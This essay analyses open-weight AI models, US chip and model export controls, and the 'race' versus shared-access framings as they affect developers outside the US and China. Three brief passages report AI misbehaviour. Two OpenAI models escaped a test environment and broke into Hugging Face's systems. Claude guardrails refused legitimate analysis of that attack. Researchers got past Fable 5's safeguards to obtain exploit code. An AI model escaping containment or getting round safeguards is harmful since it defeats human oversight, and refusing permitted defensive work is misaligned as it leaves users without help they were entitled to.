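# Open-weight AI models and access policy for developers outside the leading AI powers

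## Kinds of access to AI, and two ways of framing the policy

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model and run it on their own machines. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders use it through an app or a network connection. The difference matters most to developers in countries that do not train leading models, which is most countries. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a software firm in Nairobi or Jakarta is unlikely to train its own. What the firm can build depends heavily on which models American and Chinese developers release, the terms of release, and what the two governments permit.

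People disagree about those releases partly because they disagree about what AI policy is for. Some officials and companies treat AI as a race between countries for dominance, while others treat it as a resource to spread as widely as possible. The two views often, but not always, lead to opposite advice about open-weight models.

### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs text through the model, compares its predictions with the words that come next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make later predictions more accurate. Producing the weights costs more than writing the program. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains that the finished weights do nothing without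 "inference software" to carry out the operations they encode, but that anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that software easily.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. A firm with a few thousand clinical notes in Swahili could use them to adapt a general model for a small fraction of what the original training cost. The cheapest methods keep the original weights fixed and train a small addition to them. For example, low-rank adaptation can keep a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (about 16.8 million numbers) fixed and train two thin blocks, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product has the same shape as the original. The two thin blocks contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the original block. The resulting model can perform somewhat worse than if all its weights had been trained.

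Distillation trains one model, the "student", to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It requires the teacher's answers but not its weights, so it can work even when the teacher is closed. Developers also use it to make smaller models. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, and Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that a version with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer.

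### Five forms of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The table omits the fully closed level, where outsiders cannot use the model at all, and lists the other five roughly in order of how much control the user has.

| Form of access | Can inspect | Can change | Can keep | Can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
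| Chat product | The answers | The question and a few settings | Saved answers | The account, or the model version behind it |
| API | The answers, in bulk and by program | The instructions; on some services, the model's behaviour through fine-tuning | Its own software, data and saved outputs | The model, and any fine-tuned version of it |
| Staged access for chosen partners | Whatever the provider agrees to show | Whatever the provider agrees to | Its own findings and software, within the agreement | Its place among the partners |
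| Open weights | The weights and the model's behaviour, but not the full training record | The model itself, within the licence | A working copy | The hardware to run it, and the developer's future releases |
| Open-source AI | The weights, the code, and the data or a description of it | The model and the way it is made | A working copy and the means to study and rebuild it | The hardware to run or rebuild it |

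An imaginary firm in Nairobi builds a tool that writes up medical consultations in Swahili, and another in Jakarta builds one that drafts contracts in Indonesian. Either firm could test its idea in a chat product in an afternoon, but it could not build much on that product, because a person has to type the questions.

An API, or application programming interface, lets the firm's own software send requests to the model and use the answers. Some providers also let customers fine-tune through the API, but the result stays on the provider's servers. This suits small firms because they pay by the token (a word or piece of a word) and buy no hardware, but they have no guarantee that the service will continue. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) counts the ability of closed-model providers to restrict or block access as a strength when the user is malicious, but providers can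 cut off any other user too. R. David Edelman, a technology policy researcher at MIT, said on a podcast from the Brookings think tank, *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), that he had heard this worry from Europeans at the Munich Security Conference. They feared that their companies would build on an American API and then lose access because the provider shut them off or Washington put the model under export control.

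A provider can also leave the account open but block a particular task. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's closed Claude models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked much of the work because they treated analysing an attack the same as launching one. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a version compressed by the American chipmaker Nvidia. The case comes from Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), which argues for open weights, so the example was selected to support that position. Still, the guardrails would have hindered a firm in Jakarta at least as much as they did Hugging Face, a sophisticated American company.

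Staged access is harder to place in the order. A developer releases a model to a small group and then to larger ones, and may give outside auditors full access before the public gets any. The aim is to find faults while few people can exploit them. A chosen partner may see more than an ordinary API customer does, but the provider sets the terms and picks the partners, so the practical question for the two firms is whether they would be chosen.

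With open weights, the Nairobi firm can instead download the model, run it on its own computers, keep patients' records in the building, and fine-tune the model as it likes within the licence. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a local copy guarantees the same version of the model over time, with no dependence on an outside provider. Nobody can recall it, either. Hugging Face can take a model off its site, but existing copies keep working. This also creates risks for everyone, because a malicious user can strip out the safeguards, the developer cannot fix copies it does not control, and a firm that builds on a flawed model inherits its flaws.

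Developers also need hardware to run an open-weight model. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish a model that is available from one that is accessible, and their figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from early 2025, show the gap. At one byte each, the model's 405 billion weights fill 405 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so six chips could hold the weights, but in practice the minimum is eight, which cost about $200,000 at $25,000 a chip. At the original two bytes per weight, the model fills 810 gigabytes, and very long inputs need another 123 gigabytes of working memory. That requires twelve chips, which cost $300,000 before servers, electricity and staff. At the time, output from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, cost $15 per million tokens, so the eight chips cost as much as 13 billion tokens, which a small firm would take years to use. The firm can instead choose a smaller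 model or rent computers by the hour, but renting makes it dependent on whoever owns the machines.

### Why open weights are not the same as open source

Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. The comparison works for open-source AI but is slightly off for open weights. An open-weight release is closer to an endless supply of the finished dish, because the developer usually holds back the recipe, which is the training data and the code that turned the data into weights.

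For many purposes the weights alone are enough. The contract-drafting firm in Jakarta may never need to know how the model learned Indonesian, but it will have a problem if the model keeps misreading a point of Indonesian law and nobody outside the original company can find out which documents caused the error. Fine-tuning may hide the error without revealing its cause. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues more generally in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that without data and code, the original developer's choices become everyone else's defaults. Those choices affect many users, since about 200 models, 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads there.

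Definitions of open-source AI differ in how much they require. The strictest level in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires the weights, code and data, with no restrictions on use. The definition in Brookings' commentary requires information about the data rather than the data themselves. Licences also matter, but a free licence on the weights does not make up for missing data. Meta's Llama models have restrictive licence conditions and come without training code, so specialists do not usually count them as open source. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, comes with its data and code, but its licence limits what people may do with them.

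Politicians mostly ignore these distinctions and call all of it "open source". OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026) criticises "open washing", the use of the label for things that do not qualify for it. OpenUK is a British open-source industry body, and its report covers the AI Impact Summit held in New Delhi in February 2026. At the summit, the Indian company Sarvam launched two small language models under proprietary, non-commercial licences, and planned to reissue them as open weights a week later. When a government promises to support open source in AI, it is worth checking which row of the table it means.

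### Who makes the models in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable models and keep those models' weights private. Developers of open-weight models are spread across more countries and include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, and Meta, Nvidia, Reflection and Poolside in the United States. OpenAI also released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019. The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate that the gap in hacking ability is four to seven months.

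### The race framing

The race framing is the view that what matters in AI is a country's position relative to its rivals. Its modern form dates from 2017, when Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world" and China's State Council published a plan to build a "first-mover advantage" and lead the field by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) paired the two statements as emblematic of the period in *AGI*, a set of lecture slides.

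The American version developed in response to the Chinese plan, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces its later history. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones pull ahead. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost all mental work. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance".

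US officials have framed AI as a race with China under both President Biden and President Trump, but their idea of winning has changed. Biden's officials worried that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and they restricted China's supply of advanced chips. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. For David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, winning meant that the world runs on American technology rather than Chinese, which is a matter of market share rather than of reaching AGI first.

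The race framing also drew criticism early. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the rhetoric of a race from an actual race, which people tend to conflate, and argued that both carry risks. Competitors in a hurry may cut corners on safety and governance, and conflict may become more likely. They saw real changes behind the rhetoric, as companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states were announcing plans to lead, but they asked whether another framing could encourage collaboration instead. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) went further, arguing that the main danger was the perception of a race, because it pushes every country to deploy unsafe systems.

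### Is there a race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's later position is much stronger. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the story of an American–Chinese race for global dominance largely a fiction, promoted by Western actors, many of whom profit from it. He argues that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also concludes that the two countries are not yet racing to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the same point and adds that Washington's repeated loosening of its chip controls hardly looks like the behavior of a government determined to win.

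Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". The evidence about China is mostly what its government has published and what it has not done. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI in existing industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state programme to build AGI would need to.

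This is decent evidence, with some weaknesses. Only a small group is making the case. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two of the three people who wrote the 2026 paper also wrote the 2025 one. Public documents would not reveal a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim about China's conduct to what it does in public. Several heads of Chinese AI companies also say they want to build AGI. Edelman agrees with Chan that "race" is too simple a word, but he thinks the competitive motive runs deeper in China than in the United States, where he sees it more as a justification that politicians add afterwards.

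The criticism also applies much more to the race to AGI than to the race for users. If China is not hurrying towards AGI, the case for beating it there is much weaker. But nobody in this debate denies that American and Chinese companies compete for users in other countries, and that competition is the one that matters for open-weight models. Even if the belief in a race is false, it can do harm. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief takes hold.

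### The shared-access framing

The shared-access framing focuses on how widely the use and benefits of AI spread. The idea of technology as a common inheritance is older than AI. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* compares the current debate over AI with the one over outer space, where some states spoke of a "global commons" and an American official, Scott Pace, flatly rejected the term. As early as 2019, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* contrasted the AI race with a "global cooperation for beneficial and safe AI".

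By 2026 political leaders were using this language. At the New Delhi summit the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that AI must belong to everyone and asked for a $3 billion fund to build skills and capacity in developing countries. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted AI to be "democratised". President Macron of France said it was "not a two nation game", and objected to countries becoming only markets where foreigners supply the models and take the data. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations signed the closing declaration, which says that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. The United States and China both signed, so signing evidently does not commit a government to stop competing for the lead in AI.

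People who use the two framings differ in what they notice as well as in what they value. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that Western policymakers who watch only Washington and Beijing miss the cooperation already growing among other countries. Someone who cares only about the lead over a rival has no reason to pay attention to Nairobi unless it affects that lead.

### A worked example

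The following numbers are invented for illustration. A country is deciding whether to release a model's weights. Release would be worth 3 to the country, 5 to its rival, which could study and adapt the model, and 10 to third countries. If the country withholds the weights and nobody else offers a substitute, everyone gets 0.

| Choice | Releaser | Rival | Third countries | Lead over rival | Total |
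|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 3 | 5 | 10 | −2 | 18 |
| Withhold, no substitute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold, third countries adopt the rival's open model | 0 | 4 | x | −4 | 4 + x |

So far, the two framings give opposite answers. A government that counts only its lead withholds, because releasing is worth −2 and withholding is worth 0. If it counts everybody's gain, releasing is worth 18, so it releases.

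Now suppose the rival has an open model of its own, and third countries will adopt it if they cannot get this one. Their adoption is worth 4 to the rival. Withholding then leaves the country 4 behind, while release leaves it 2 behind, so release is the better choice on the race view as well. It is still better on the shared view unless the rival's model is worth more than 14 to third countries. The government's choice on the race view changes because it has a new estimate of what happens if it withholds the model, not because it has become more generous.

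If *p* is the probability that third countries turn to the rival when the model is withheld, withholding gives an expected lead of −4*p*, and release is better whenever *p* is above one half. Two people who both want their country to win, and who agree on every other number, will disagree about open weights if one puts *p* at 0.3 and the other at 0.7. They may also disagree about whether the rival would gain 5 from the release. If it already has models nearly as good, it might gain only 2; the lead is then +1, and release is better even when *p* is zero. Or they may doubt that release would keep third countries away from the rival's model. If half of them adopted it anyway, the rival would gain another 2, the lead would fall from −2 to −4, and release would be no better than withholding even when *p* is 1.

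The total in the last column does not include harm. A supporter of shared access would oppose release if they expected criminals to use the model to do damage greater than 18. A mistaken release would be permanent because nobody can recall the weights.

*Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, takes American leadership as the goal and uses it to argue both for and against releasing model weights openly. Rival countries could use American weights to save the cost of training, improve their armed forces and defeat the purpose of the chip controls. But free American models would also attract users abroad who might otherwise choose a rival's, and would help the United States set norms. The agency said it did not know how much American open models added to rivals' AI development.

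At the time, it judged many American open models to be more advanced than most closed models from other countries. A rival had much to gain from the American models, and third countries had few good alternatives. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models have since given third countries some good alternatives, which raises *p* and probably lowers the 5. This also helps to explain why Brookings' commentary of August 2026, whose stated concern is American leadership, treats obstacles to American open-weight models as the greatest threat to that leadership. The case for withholding is stronger for a model well ahead of anything the rival has, because the rival's gain is large and third countries cannot get an equal model elsewhere.

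## The case for keeping a lead by restricting access

Many American officials and some American AI executives think the United States is well ahead of its rivals in AI and should protect that lead by controlling access to chips, weights and the best models. Policies based on this view can change overnight what outside developers are able to use. On 12 June 2026, after a government order, Anthropic switched off two new models for all customers worldwide.

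### What a lead is supposed to buy

The official argument starts from what a rival could do with powerful AI. In its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, warns that computing power can support models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms.

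If that is the danger, a small lead is not very reassuring. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had once aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that for advanced chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for restricting China's access to chips in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that building AI better than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips. Both countries would have such systems if China could buy that many, he argued, but otherwise the United States and its allies would have them alone for a while. They might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

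A lead may also allow time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to get safety right. A developer eight months ahead could spend five months testing a dangerous model and fixing its faults, and still be first. If it were one month ahead, the same work would leave it four months behind, so it would be tempted to skip the tests. This argument assumes that the leader will use the time for caution rather than to get further ahead, and export rules do not require this.

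The rest of the argument is about how AI technology could leak to the rival. Anyone can download a published model, including the rival's army. A buyer in a neutral country can resell a chip, or rent it out by the hour to a customer in Shanghai. Developers can train another model on a closed model's answers. On this view, Nairobi and Jakarta matter mainly as places a chip or a model could pass through, though the argument involves no ill will towards developers there.

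### Chip controls, 2022 to 2026

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. Under an export control, the seller needs a licence to send the goods abroad, and officials can announce in advance how they will treat applications. A "presumption of denial" means they will normally refuse.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the rules a landmark in relations between the two countries. A year later the administration tightened them. In comments that CNAS (2023) published, Paul Scharre said the task was difficult because the government wanted to keep leading chips from China without holding back American business more than necessary.

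BIS had to tighten the controls because the first version had loopholes. It had relied heavily on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips pass data to each other. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that manufacturers could understate this figure or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. Chinese developers could also make up for weaker chips by using many more of them, which was inefficient but worked. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls had aimed to stop Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres (smaller is more advanced). BIS kept adding to the rules. In December 2024 it put 140 more companies and organisations on its Entity List, a register of buyers who need special permission. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that some were Japanese, South Korean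 and Singaporean.

The controls also apply to Chinese companies abroad. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that a licence requirement from November 2023 still covers subsidiaries of companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, wherever the subsidiaries operate. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) says this resolved a doubt created by later rule changes. For a firm in Jakarta, this means a Chinese cloud company with a data centre nearby cannot freely install Nvidia's best chips there.

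Buying Chinese chips instead also carries legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could break American export law and that penalties could include imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*.

Washington kept these limits on third countries but loosened the main one on China. The chip controls remain in force, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's powerful H200, its equivalents and anything weaker. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, the seller must certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply, and must submit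 the chips for testing in the United States.

### The Diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last full week, the Biden administration tried to expand the controls on China into a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country, with exemptions for some. It sorted countries into three groups.

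| Group | Who was in it | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries and territories, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Largely free of the licence requirement |
| Most of the world | Including Kenya, Indonesia, India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland | Limited to a national quota for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centres |
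| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Including China and Russia | Presumption of denial |

The quota for a country in the middle group was 790 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's speed. An Nvidia H100 counts as about 15,800 units, so the quota came to roughly 50,000 H100s over three years. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer, did not count towards it. The quota would not have affected the Nairobi firm from the earlier example, which needs eight or twelve chips, but it might have constrained an Indonesian company that wanted to train a large model or build a national cloud service.

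The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Developers needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more to most of the world. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a third of the threshold. The control applied to copies of the weights and did not stop a customer in Nairobi from using a covered model through an API.

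Published weights were exempt from the licence requirement, whatever the training had cost. Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt, since a rival could download something better. The control's scope would therefore have shrunk as open models improved. Oddly, a developer above the threshold needed a licence to send the weights to one customer in Jakarta but not to publish them.

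Compliance was due to begin on 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Two days earlier, after protests from American companies and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS formally removed the country system and the control on weights in November 2026, and stated that it had never enforced the rule. No foreign customer therefore lost a model or a chip to an enforcement action under it, but buyers in the middle group spent four months planning for quotas and then waited a long time to learn what would replace them.

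### The order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In Munich, Edelman heard Europeans worry that Washington might put an American API under export control. That happened in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners who use it to defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards.

Three days later, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody but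 kept its other models available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The order went much further than the Diffusion rule would have, because it restricted the use of a model that never left Anthropic's servers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls it the first known use of export controls of its kind. The order's legal basis was open to question because providing computing power over the cloud had not counted as an export for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House passes Remote Access Security Act*.

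The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

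Access returned in stages, and foreigners waited longest for Mythos 5, the more powerful model. On 26 June the department dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, all American. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that there were around 100. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to its foreign partners. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department keeps the power to withdraw access.

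Anthropic objected to the June order although it largely accepts the argument for keeping a lead. Amodei had called for stronger chip controls, and the company repeated in its statement that governments should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence, and said the order had neither. Such a process would also have helped foreign customers, who had no notice and no way to appeal.

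### The request to limit GPT-5.6

While the order on Fable 5 was still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed, and opened a preview on 26 June to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The selection process was unclear even to OpenAI. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, its executives said that the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback, and that they could not share details of how the White House decided. They expected to add some international partners the following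 week.

OpenAI confirmed the government's request in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, and said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and "global partners". This time, the restriction applied regardless of nationality. An American firm outside the preview had to wait just as one in Nairobi did, and both could keep using OpenAI's older models.

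The wait for GPT-5.6 was short, with OpenAI setting a public launch for 9 July after more testing by CAISI. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying that decisions on release "rest entirely with the companies" and that an executive order of 2 June bars any compulsory licence for releasing a model. If the official is right, no law required the delay. That is only partly good for an outside developer, who can read and plan around a published rule but not an informal request.

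### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips can rent them, for example by contracting with a data centre in Malaysia and training its models over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this a path of least resistance for companies that want to get round the controls. The Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such renting under export law, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but still needs the Senate's approval.

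Without waiting for the Senate, BIS brought its own rule on remote access into effect on 19 November 2026. The rule controls the chips rather than the rental itself. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

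Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s, at one data centre or across several linked ones. At 40% of their top speed, that many H100s would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule leaves Chinese customers enough capacity for ordinary business and small models, but not for training at the frontier. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use.

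A second part of the same rule affects outside developers more directly. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are too likely to pass the chips on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta without a licence, while the Indonesian firm that wants eight H100s for its contract-drafting model needs one. Kenya is not on the list, but the Commerce Secretary can add countries. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

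The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also promises to promote "the global adoption of American technology". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The exemption helps reconcile the two aims by letting American computing spread through the five countries as long as American companies own it. This suits Washington better than it suits a government that wants a national cloud. Singapore was reviewing the rule when it came out, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). The rule is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

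### The dispute over distillation

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so even perfect control of chips and weights would not stop it. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, and Anthropic has since made similar accusations against Chinese developers. People who favour restriction see distillation as a way for a rival to close much of the gap without paying for the original research.

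Buying a model's answers to train a copy is cheap. OpenAI priced output from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, at $30 per million tokens, so a million answers of a thousand tokens each would cost $30,000. To make a frontier model from those answers, the copier would also need a capable base model and chips to train on. A busy, honest customer can easily buy a million answers, so a provider cannot identify a copier by volume alone.

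Closed providers' terms of service therefore typically forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. The providers may also check customers' identities, block some countries, and hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. It is harder to say whether copying in breach of those terms is theft. Developers routinely distil their own models, and American companies trained theirs on other people's writing, often without asking. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argues that such terms may be hard to enforce, partly because copyright rarely protects machine-written text.

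The contract limits can catch people who don't want to copy anyone's model. Suppose the Nairobi firm has three thousand real clinical notes, too few for good results, and wants a closed model to generate fifty thousand more in Swahili so it can fine-tune an open-weight model that runs inside the clinic. The fine-tuned model perhaps doesn't compete with the provider today, but it might if the provider starts selling its own tool for doctors. The firm could ask for permission, or it could go ahead and risk losing its account. The terms mostly deter people who intend to follow them, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has already decided to ignore the contract.

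The firm could instead use a teacher model whose licence expressly permits distillation, such as DeepSeek's R1. A restriction meant to slow Chinese developers can therefore give a law-abiding Kenyan firm a reason to build on a Chinese model.

### Weights that are already public

Nobody can recall published weights, so an export rule has to act on something else. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate. A downloaded model is not, and the Diffusion rule conceded as much with its exemption. (Proposals to stop American developers publishing weights in the first place are a separate matter, and they would not reach Chinese developers.)

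The June order had the same problem. If Anthropic's tests were right, foreign users lost access to a model because of a weakness they could have reproduced with Kimi K2.7 on their own machines. This doesn't mean Kimi matches Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. The case for restricting Mythos was stronger than for restricting Fable, and Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos from the start.

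If the British estimate of the gap in hacking ability holds, withholding a closed model gives defenders roughly four to seven months before attackers can download an equally capable one. That time is useful to a bank or a hospital with old software to repair. But defenders need the strong model during those months, and the June order took it away from them too. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order covered cyber defenders in partner countries. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied security experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift it. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that leading voices called the decision an own goal.

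### Who pays, and where they go instead

China was the main target of most of these measures, but much of the burden fell on other countries. The Diffusion rule would have put quotas on Poland and Switzerland. The order on Claude applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese army unit. From November 2026, a seller needs a licence to send an H200 to a local firm in Jakarta as well as in Shanghai.

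Supporters can reply that when a control exempts friendly countries, restricted buyers soon get access through them, and the trade in rented chips shows that this is a real problem. That problem justifies the part of the November rule about Chinese customers better than the part about Indonesian ones. A data centre can find out who its large customers are, but the part about Indonesian customers burdens every buyer in the country because some of them might resell.

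The more awkward objection for someone who wants America to stay ahead is that restricting access sends buyers to China. In the worked example from the previous section, withholding access stops being worthwhile once third countries are likely enough to turn to the rival's model. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) summarises CNBC reporting from the weeks of the June restrictions. The start-up Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek. The American company Coinbase and the Canadian company Shopify were using Chinese open-weight models, including Qwen 3 and GLM-5.2.

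This shows that good substitutes exist and that serious companies will use them. It is weaker evidence that the restrictions caused the switch, because the companies said they switched to save money, and Chinese models were already cheap before June. No company in the article moved to a Chinese model because Washington had cut it off. The order lasted less than three weeks, hardly long enough for a company to rebuild its products. A longer or second order would be a better test. The first has at least given firms outside the United States a reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, and for now many of the best candidates are Chinese.

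### Have the chip controls worked?

The best reply is that Chinese developers would probably have trained larger models and served more customers if they had been able to buy as many advanced chips as they wanted since 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no reason to praise American policy, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Amodei drew the same conclusion from DeepSeek's success in early 2025, arguing that the company had done well with the chips it managed to get and would have done better with more.

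Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post from a computing infrastructure company, claims that the controls have widened the gap in computing power between the United States and China. A blog post is weak evidence for such a large claim, but it is plausible that the gap has widened. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, which helps it build better frontier models. If so, the ban that preceded the sales was probably holding China back.

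It is harder to say how much of the American lead comes from the controls. American companies were ahead before October 2022 and have spent far more since. The controls also gave Chinese developers a reason to get more out of each chip and gave Huawei a protected market for its own chips. A large gap in chips has produced a lead of only months in models, which suggests that the controls limit how much China can train and run more than they limit the quality of its best model.

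The evidence on chips does little to support the other restrictions. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, for example, it did not reduce the number of chips Chinese laboratories had.

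## The case for leading by spreading American models

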